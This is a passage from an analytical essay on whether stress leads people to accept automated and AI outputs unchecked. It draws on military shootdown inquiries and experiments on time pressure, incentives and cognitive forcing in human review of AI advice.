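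The figures also show that an error can be rare across all flights but common among the targets crews fire on. Patriot units fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If Patriot had misclassified only those two, its error rate would have been about one in 20,000 flights. It may have misclassified other aircraft that crews decided not to shoot at. Those decisions would be direct evidence of successful checking, but the board's summary does not include a count of them.

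### USS Vincennes, where the computer was right

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after mistaking the airliner for an F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board died. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

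The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reports that the inquiry found that Aegis had worked properly and operators had misinterpreted their screens. *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* puts the airliner at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it.

On the Vincennes, the useful check would have been to compare what people were saying with the automated output. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately verifying information passed to the captain. Another ship, USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

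Official sources support a role for stress more strongly here than in the other cases. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the inquiry had found that the captain and crew were under severe stress. The inquiry, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, was more cautious, concluding that stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The captain also had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire, so he faced threat and time pressure at once.

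If stress did contribute, it led people away from a correct automated output, which is a serious problem for any claim that stress simply makes people defer to machines. The crew's error is compatible with the narrower claim that stress strengthens whatever a person already treats as central. On the Vincennes, that may have been the belief that an attack was coming. The error is also consistent with the experimental finding that people under threat need less evidence to reach an unwelcome conclusion. But a theory that fits both the Patriot shootings and the Vincennes needs a way to predict which cue people will follow, and neither inquiry provides one.

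The aftermath shows the danger of relying on witnesses. In the first official account, the airliner was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without recorded data, investigators might have concluded that the crew had read their displays correctly.

### Two recent cases

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 while Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking its strike group with missiles and drones. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, a military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the group had taken for a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. This looks more like a failure to act on contrary evidence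 than a failure to see it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the attack as an added stress on the crews, but that description does not show how the stress affected their judgement.

Less is known about the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is unclear what the operators saw, what they checked or whether they were stressed.

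### The crews who never reach an accident report

Because investigators study failures, a factor can look important when it makes no difference. Suppose 200 crews in frightening emergencies get the first diagnosis wrong, and those who don't recheck it crash. If 10% don't recheck and stress has no effect on that share, there are 20 accidents, whereas if stress doubles it, there are 40. In both cases, every accident involves a stressed crew that did not recheck. To tell whether stress mattered, investigators would need to know how many stressed crews did recheck, and how often calm crews with the same problem did not.

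Hindsight also makes accidents harder to interpret. Investigators at Kegworth knew to look at the vibration gauge, while the pilots faced a whole panel and already had a plausible explanation. Trimble writes that a longer look at the instruments should have made the faulty engine apparent. That is probably right, but testing it would require giving the same readings to pilots in a simulator who did not know which engine was faulty.

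The table compares the four main cases with what a clear example would require.

| Case | Was the automated output wrong? | Was contrary evidence within reach? | Did the crew fail to use it? | What is the evidence of stress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern 401 | No | Yes | Yes, until the last seconds | None reported |
| Kegworth | There was no automated advice | Yes | Yes | Inferred from the emergency |
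| Patriot and the Tornado | Yes | Very little, except by waiting | They checked the transponder but did not wait | Perceived threat and a one-minute limit |
| USS Vincennes | No | Yes, on the ship's own displays | Yes, or they misread it | An official finding, cautiously worded |

None of these accidents meets every requirement for showing the mechanism at work, but one well-recorded exception is enough to refute a sweeping claim. Eastern 401 is good evidence that a crew can ignore correct instruments without any obvious stress. The Vincennes case counts against the idea that stressed people always side with the automation.

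Accidents can also justify a remedy before anyone has settled the cause. After Kegworth, Trimble recommended adding a signal to alert pilots when a vibration gauge reached its maximum, which could help a crew that was frightened, busy or convinced it had found the fault. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control over firing decisions, but this would do little for a battery as isolated as the one that shot down the Tornado unless its operators also had better information.

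## How far does this apply to people who review AI outputs?

The crew of Eastern 401 knew where to look to catch their descent: at an altimeter. People who review AI outputs often have no such obvious place to check. A lawyer with an AI summary of a contract, or a programmer with a page of AI-written code, has to work out what could be wrong and then find evidence that would show it.

### Instruments and documents

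An operator usually has a short list of checks that someone else wrote. In AutoCAMS, most diagnoses needed two to four readings, and the students had practised opening them. A reviewer's checks depend on what the AI system produced, so they may be different every time, and often nobody has written them down.

The reviewer may also get evidence from the system under review, such as quotations supplied with a summary, a region marked on a scan to support a diagnosis, or tests supplied with code. The table gives examples of checks that use other evidence and checks that mostly repeat the system's own work.

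| AI output | Uses other evidence | Mostly repeats the AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a file | Searching the file for facts that would change the decision | Asking the same system whether the summary is complete |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Reading the scan before seeing the diagnosis | Looking only at the region the system marked |
| Piece of code | Running it on cases the reviewer chose | Running only the tests the system wrote |

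A link from a summary to the original page gives the reviewer a partial check. The page is real evidence, and reading it can reveal a false statement. But the system chose the page, so a reviewer who only follows links will not come across anything the system left out. Links therefore help much more against commission errors than against omission errors.

### Two minutes with a summary

Suppose an emergency doctor has two minutes to decide whether to give a patient a drug that dissolves blood clots. The patient's record runs to 200 pages, and an AI system has summarised it in 12 statements. Reading the summary takes 30 seconds, and checking each statement against the record takes another 30, so the doctor has time to check three of the 12.

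If one statement is false and the doctor checks three at random, the chance of finding it is 25%. If links cut each check to 15 seconds, the doctor can check six, and the chance rises to 50%. A doctor who knows that only two of the statements matter for this drug can check both with time to spare.

Now suppose that all 12 statements are true, but the summary leaves out a stomach bleed that a nurse recorded on page 140, which would make the drug dangerous. None of the links leads to that page. The doctor could skim 18 pages in the remaining 90 seconds, at five seconds a page, which gives a 9% chance of reaching the right one. Searching the record for "bleed" would be much faster, but the doctor would have to think of doing that.

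In the earlier formula for accepting wrong recommendations, *c* was the chance of a cross-check. For a reviewer, it helps to split *c* into the chance *t* of thinking of the right check and the chance *o* of then carrying it out:

*c* = *t* × *o*

For an operator with a fixed list of instruments, *t* is close to 1. If *o* is 80% and *d*, the chance of accepting a wrong output after checking it, is 10%, the operator accepts 28% of wrong outputs. With the same *o* and *d*, a doctor who thinks of the right check only 60% of the time accepts 57%. Making the record easier to search would raise *o*, but even with *o* at 100% the doctor would accept 46%. Raising *t* to 90% with *o* still at 80%, perhaps with a printed list of what to look for before giving this drug, would reduce the share accepted to 35%.

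If stress lowers *o* from 80% to 50% for both of them, the operator's share rises from 28% to 55% and the doctor's from 57% to 73%. The doctor still does worse, but stress adds 16 percentage points for the doctor and 27 for the operator, because the doctor was already missing many checks when calm. Stress might also lower *t*, since thinking of a missing fact takes recall and working memory, although the evidence that stress impairs recall is mixed.

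Of the four premises that lead from stress to unchecked acceptance, the premise that the automated output is a central cue transfers best. In a patient's record, the AI summary is short, comes first, and may be the only part the doctor reads. The claim that stress reduces the range of cues people use is about human attention, so it is as uncertain in a hospital as in a cockpit.

The premise that independent evidence is a peripheral cue, which a stressed person stops using, transfers worst to people who review AI outputs. A frightened pilot might stop using a gauge at the edge of the panel, but page 140 isn't a cue for the doctor until the doctor looks for it. A narrower range of cues therefore doesn't explain why the doctor misses it. A reduced willingness to search might explain it, like that of Keinan's students, who answered before calling up every alternative.

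The job also affects whether people act on the cues they still notice. The doctor has to decide within two minutes, but an analyst who doubts a summary of a financial report can often ask for another day.

### What each kind of pressure changes

Experiments on AI advice have mostly used deadlines and financial stakes. Under the earlier inequality for a worthwhile check, financial stakes should make people check more because they raise *g*, the gain from correcting a mistake, while a deadline should make people check less because it raises *k*, the burden of checking.

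A heavy workload also raises *k*, because checking takes attention away from other tasks. Threat could raise both *g* and *k*. It might also lower *h*, the chance that a check catches a mistake, if frightened people take in less of what they open. We therefore can't tell from experiments on money and deadlines how threat affects checking.

### Deadlines

Early experiments on deadlines and AI advice gave mixed results. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study by Cao and colleagues in which people made a judgement, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Giving people less time for the first judgement did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it, perhaps because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

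In a logic puzzle designed by Swaroop and colleagues, people used symptoms and a set of rules to choose a medicine for an imaginary sick alien. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of the design used no timers. In the other half, one timer counted down the session and another showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. People could exceed that limit, so they were under time pressure but could still check the AI's recommendation.

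When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people without timers matched the AI's answer 41% of the time when it was wrong or inferior, and people with timers matched it 59% of the time. Some of that increase may be coincidence, because hurried people make more mistakes of their own, and these will sometimes match the AI's. Among people without the AI, the average score fell from 66% to 51% with timers.

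In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers, and the increase was not significant. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared. Rice's students had also kept their hurried way of working when they had more time.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

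The researchers counted automation bias when a staff member's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in DNA testing, and the second followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened 38 times in 560, or about 7%, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was larger under the countdown, at 28 percentage points compared with 19. The average weight people gave the AI's estimate also rose under the countdown, from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports almost the same increase.

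The gap between the two sessions makes both results harder to interpret. People who estimate the same image twice seldom give the same number, and nobody repeated the estimates without the AI for comparison, so some of the 38 estimates might have crossed the threshold without the AI. The weight also counts changes from the first estimate that have nothing to do with the AI, so it could rise if the countdown merely made people's estimates more erratic. The 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right, so the error rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher than 7%.

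A larger experiment found no sign that a deadline made people follow wrong AI answers more often. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and give the tempting answer to others. In one of the three main experiments, 485 people had either 30 seconds per problem or no time limit.

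| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved a problem correctly with no chatbot available | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The time limit made people worse at the problems but no more likely to consult the chatbot or follow it. Consulting the chatbot also takes time, so a short limit may discourage both asking it questions and checking its answers. Shaw and Nave marked an answer as wrong if time ran out. If they also counted these unanswered problems as cases of not following the chatbot, they might have missed an increase in following it among people who answered in time.

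The researchers told online participants not to use outside help, so participants could check the chatbot's answer only by solving the problem themselves. Looking up a patient's record is different because people may be able to open the right page even when they could not work out the answer.

### Explanations under pressure

In the hotel-review experiment by Haduong and Smith, people under the 30-second limit finished about ten seconds early on average. Haduong and Smith suggest that participants were anxious about running out of time, but they inferred this from the early finishes and did not measure anxiety. Leaving ten seconds could also be a sensible precaution, since participants would lose 50 cents by going over.

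The revised version of their paper shows that the effects of pressure depended on whether people saw only the AI's prediction or also saw highlighted words or a reason written by ChatGPT. The table compares each group's decisions under pressure with its decisions when there was no penalty or time limit.

| What people saw | Threat of losing money: kept a right answer against wrong advice | Threat of losing money: switched to correct advice | Time limit: kept a right answer against wrong advice | Time limit: switched to correct advice |
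|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Less often | Little change | Less often | Little change |
| Highlighted words | No change | More often | Less often | Less often |
| ChatGPT's reason | Less often | Less often | Less often | Less often |

The threat of losing money helped one group take good advice but made another group worse at both parts of the task. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's explanations gave people little real evidence. The researchers asked it to explain why a review had a particular label, and it could produce a reason for either label. A reviewer under pressure might find these reasons convincing or learn to distrust them all, and neither would help the reviewer tell good advice from bad.

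These patterns are tentative. Haduong and Smith report that pressure significantly predicted overall accuracy, but did not significantly predict how often people kept a right answer or switched to one. The type of explanation did predict how often they kept a right answer.

The threat of losing money also seems to have made people more careful but no more accurate. Haduong and Smith report that people facing a loss took 40% longer over their first judgement and 10% longer to consider the advice. They also state that people averaged 30 seconds per review with or without the threat, which is hard to reconcile with those increases, but neither result suggests that people rushed. People can barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones, so *h* was close to zero and extra care had little chance of revealing a mistake.

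### Money at stake

Money helped more in a task where many people knew or could remember the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they did not know. The researchers had chosen questions that their AI system almost always got wrong.

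In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the results when AI advice was available.

| How the advice appeared | Questions on which people asked for it, out of six | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| On request, payment rule stated once | 5.4 without money at stake, 4.9 with it | 10% without, 17% with |
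| On request, reminder at every question | 5.3 without, 4.5 with | 11% without, 16% with |
| Automatically | Not applicable | 7% without, 14% with |

With money at stake, people asked for advice less and answered correctly more often. In the experiment where advice appeared automatically, people could not avoid seeing the wrong answer, so their improvement must have come from overriding it more often.

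The incentive recovered only part of the accuracy people lost by having the AI's advice, since people with no AI and no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time. It also did not stop people from making guesses that lost them money, even though answering "I don't know" to every question would have lost them nothing. In the first experiment with payments, people with access to the AI were right 17% of the time, said they did not know 2% of the time and were otherwise wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without the AI.

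Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who overrode the AI looked for the answer elsewhere. Some may have searched the web and others trusted their memory. The result is good evidence that money can reduce reliance on bad advice, but it doesn't show that money led to more cross-checking.

Shaw and Nave found a larger effect when they combined money with feedback. In an experiment with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

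The experiment can't show how much of this came from the money. Feedback exposed the chatbot's mistakes almost immediately, much as the red alarm did in AutoCAMS. People who review AI outputs at work rarely get feedback so quickly.

These AI systems were also wrong far more often than many systems people use at work. Frequent errors help researchers measure how people respond to bad advice, but they also make overriding the system a better strategy than it would usually be. If a system is wrong only once in 200 answers, higher stakes might lead people to follow it more, especially if they doubt their own judgement.

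### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers can use cognitive forcing to try to make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the approach to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and having a doctor name a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first. For AI advice, the usual version is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's.

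In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked the versions that worked best. Later results are less consistent. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have increased automation bias. The same review describes attempts to help people catch a language model's false statements by having them read the source, highlight parts of it or form their own view first.

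Swaroop and colleagues tested the usual version under time pressure. In their larger experiment, one group saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and another answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

| When the advice appeared | Matched wrong or inferior advice: no timers | Matched wrong or inferior advice: timers | Time per puzzle: no timers | Time per puzzle: timers |
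|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

With timers, people who answered first followed bad advice significantly less than those who didn't. But the data are not precise enough to show that answering first protects people from the effect of time pressure. Timers increased how often people's answers matched bad advice by 8 percentage points among those who answered first and 18 points among the others. The reported standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly −7 to 27 points for the difference between those increases.

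Answering first also did little for overall performance. With timers, the group that answered first averaged 76%, compared with 74% for the group that saw the advice immediately, and took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. People who followed bad advice less often may also have followed good advice less often. Answering first could still be worthwhile in a job where the AI's mistakes are much more harmful than missed opportunities to use it.

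Forming an independent judgement of a long file means reading it, which takes up the time that the summary was supposed to save. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment that shows this trade-off. Its task is the closest in these studies to the emergency doctor's. The 393 participants imagined being city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and wrote an essay to justify their decision.

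Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could ask a chatbot questions about the documents the whole time, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays, averaging 3.80 with early access and 3.49 with continuous access, compared with 2.75 for people who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who began by working alone tended to do better. They gained a lot from the extra time, while people who had started with the chatbot gained little. The interaction between time and access was statistically significant, but Zhi and colleagues describe the disadvantage of early access with 30 minutes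 only as a trend.

Among people given 30 minutes, those who had used the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. This could weaken later checks, because someone who remembers a document can notice that an AI statement contradicts it without looking anything up. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed, so they probably would not have noticed the problem.

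Zhi and colleagues set out to test how well people reasoned with the chatbot, not whether they caught its errors, and found no case in their trials in which it misrepresented a document. If the chatbot had left out the leaked cost estimate, starting with the chatbot might have been a disadvantage even with 10 minutes. The result does suggest that a hospital should not simply tell rushed doctors to read the record before the summary, because the doctors may run out of time before they reach the useful parts of either.

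### Cadets and ambulance crews

Most of these participants did online tasks in which a mistake had little consequence for them. Studies of people who train for emergencies would be more useful, particularly since press reports on the Minab strike allege over-reliance on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 university-educated people of a similar age from nine countries.

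Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

When the AI's advice was wrong in those easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, trust in AI, experience with it and performance in practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues also give unadjusted rates of 3.9% and 9.0%. These are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

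The paper's other main finding, that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, is doubtful. The random assignment implies that about half of the advice was correct, so both groups would have had to reject roughly 90% of the correct advice. The count probably includes rounds in which people had already given the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain why cadets followed less wrong advice than the public, but they acknowledge that their study can't prove this. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI. The cadets all came from one American institution and were much better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the public. These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of training, even with statistical adjustment. Both groups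 had time limits, so we can't learn the effect of time pressure by comparing them, and nobody was in danger.

One result suggests that the cadets considered how reliable the advice was likely to be. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the advisor as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). But that description is evidence about the system in general, and the cadets could use it without checking any particular answer.

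In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American paramedics and emergency medical technicians, who do face danger and severe time pressure. One said that in high-pressure situations "you get tunnel vision" and might miss parts of a patient's history that would come up in a calmer conversation. Several said that under stress they fall back on their training and work through the basic steps of a protocol.

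Hou and colleagues cite a simulated heart emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still performed well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse. Most people who review AI outputs have no rehearsed check to rely on under stress. An ambulance service could have crews practise confirming allergies, current drugs and recent bleeding before they act on any AI summary. In the formula, this practice would keep *t* high when a crew member is too stressed to think of what to ask.

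The interviews also give a reason for optimism. Nineteen of the 25 interviewees had learned to expect errors in information from emergency dispatchers, and crews assessed each patient themselves instead of relying on it. One interviewee had arrived at calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Frequent, visible failures seem to have made checking routine, so an AI system that fails less often may not have the same effect.

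In interviews by Hou and colleagues, fifteen participants worried that AI would add to their mental workload or distract them, and four said that using it could take too long, especially if they had to verify its output against other sources. These concerns are mostly expectations, because crews rarely used AI during emergencies. The researchers did not observe anyone checking an AI recommendation, so we can't tell from the interviews whether crews with tunnel vision would trust the output, ignore it or never look at the screen.

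### Measuring stress and checking together

No published study appears to have measured acute stress in people reviewing AI outputs and recorded whether they consulted independent sources. McGuire and Bernkopf, and Yang and colleagues, measured stress in people who had an AI partner or advisor, but gave them no independent sources to consult. Zhi and colleagues gave people documents to consult, but used a deadline to put them under pressure.

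The city-council task could be adapted to fill this gap. Participants could start with an AI summary of the seven documents. The summary would contain one false statement and leave out one important fact. Half the participants would work under threat of shock. The experiment would use the same controls as the proposed AutoCAMS experiment, including no deadline and a comparison group without the AI. The researchers would log every document participants opened and every term they searched for.

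Giving half of each group a short list of questions to answer from the documents would help explain any loss of checking. If stressed people had failed to think of the right check, the list should help them find the missing fact. If they still didn't open the documents, the problem would be their willingness to search, and if they opened them but missed the contradiction, it would be what they took in.
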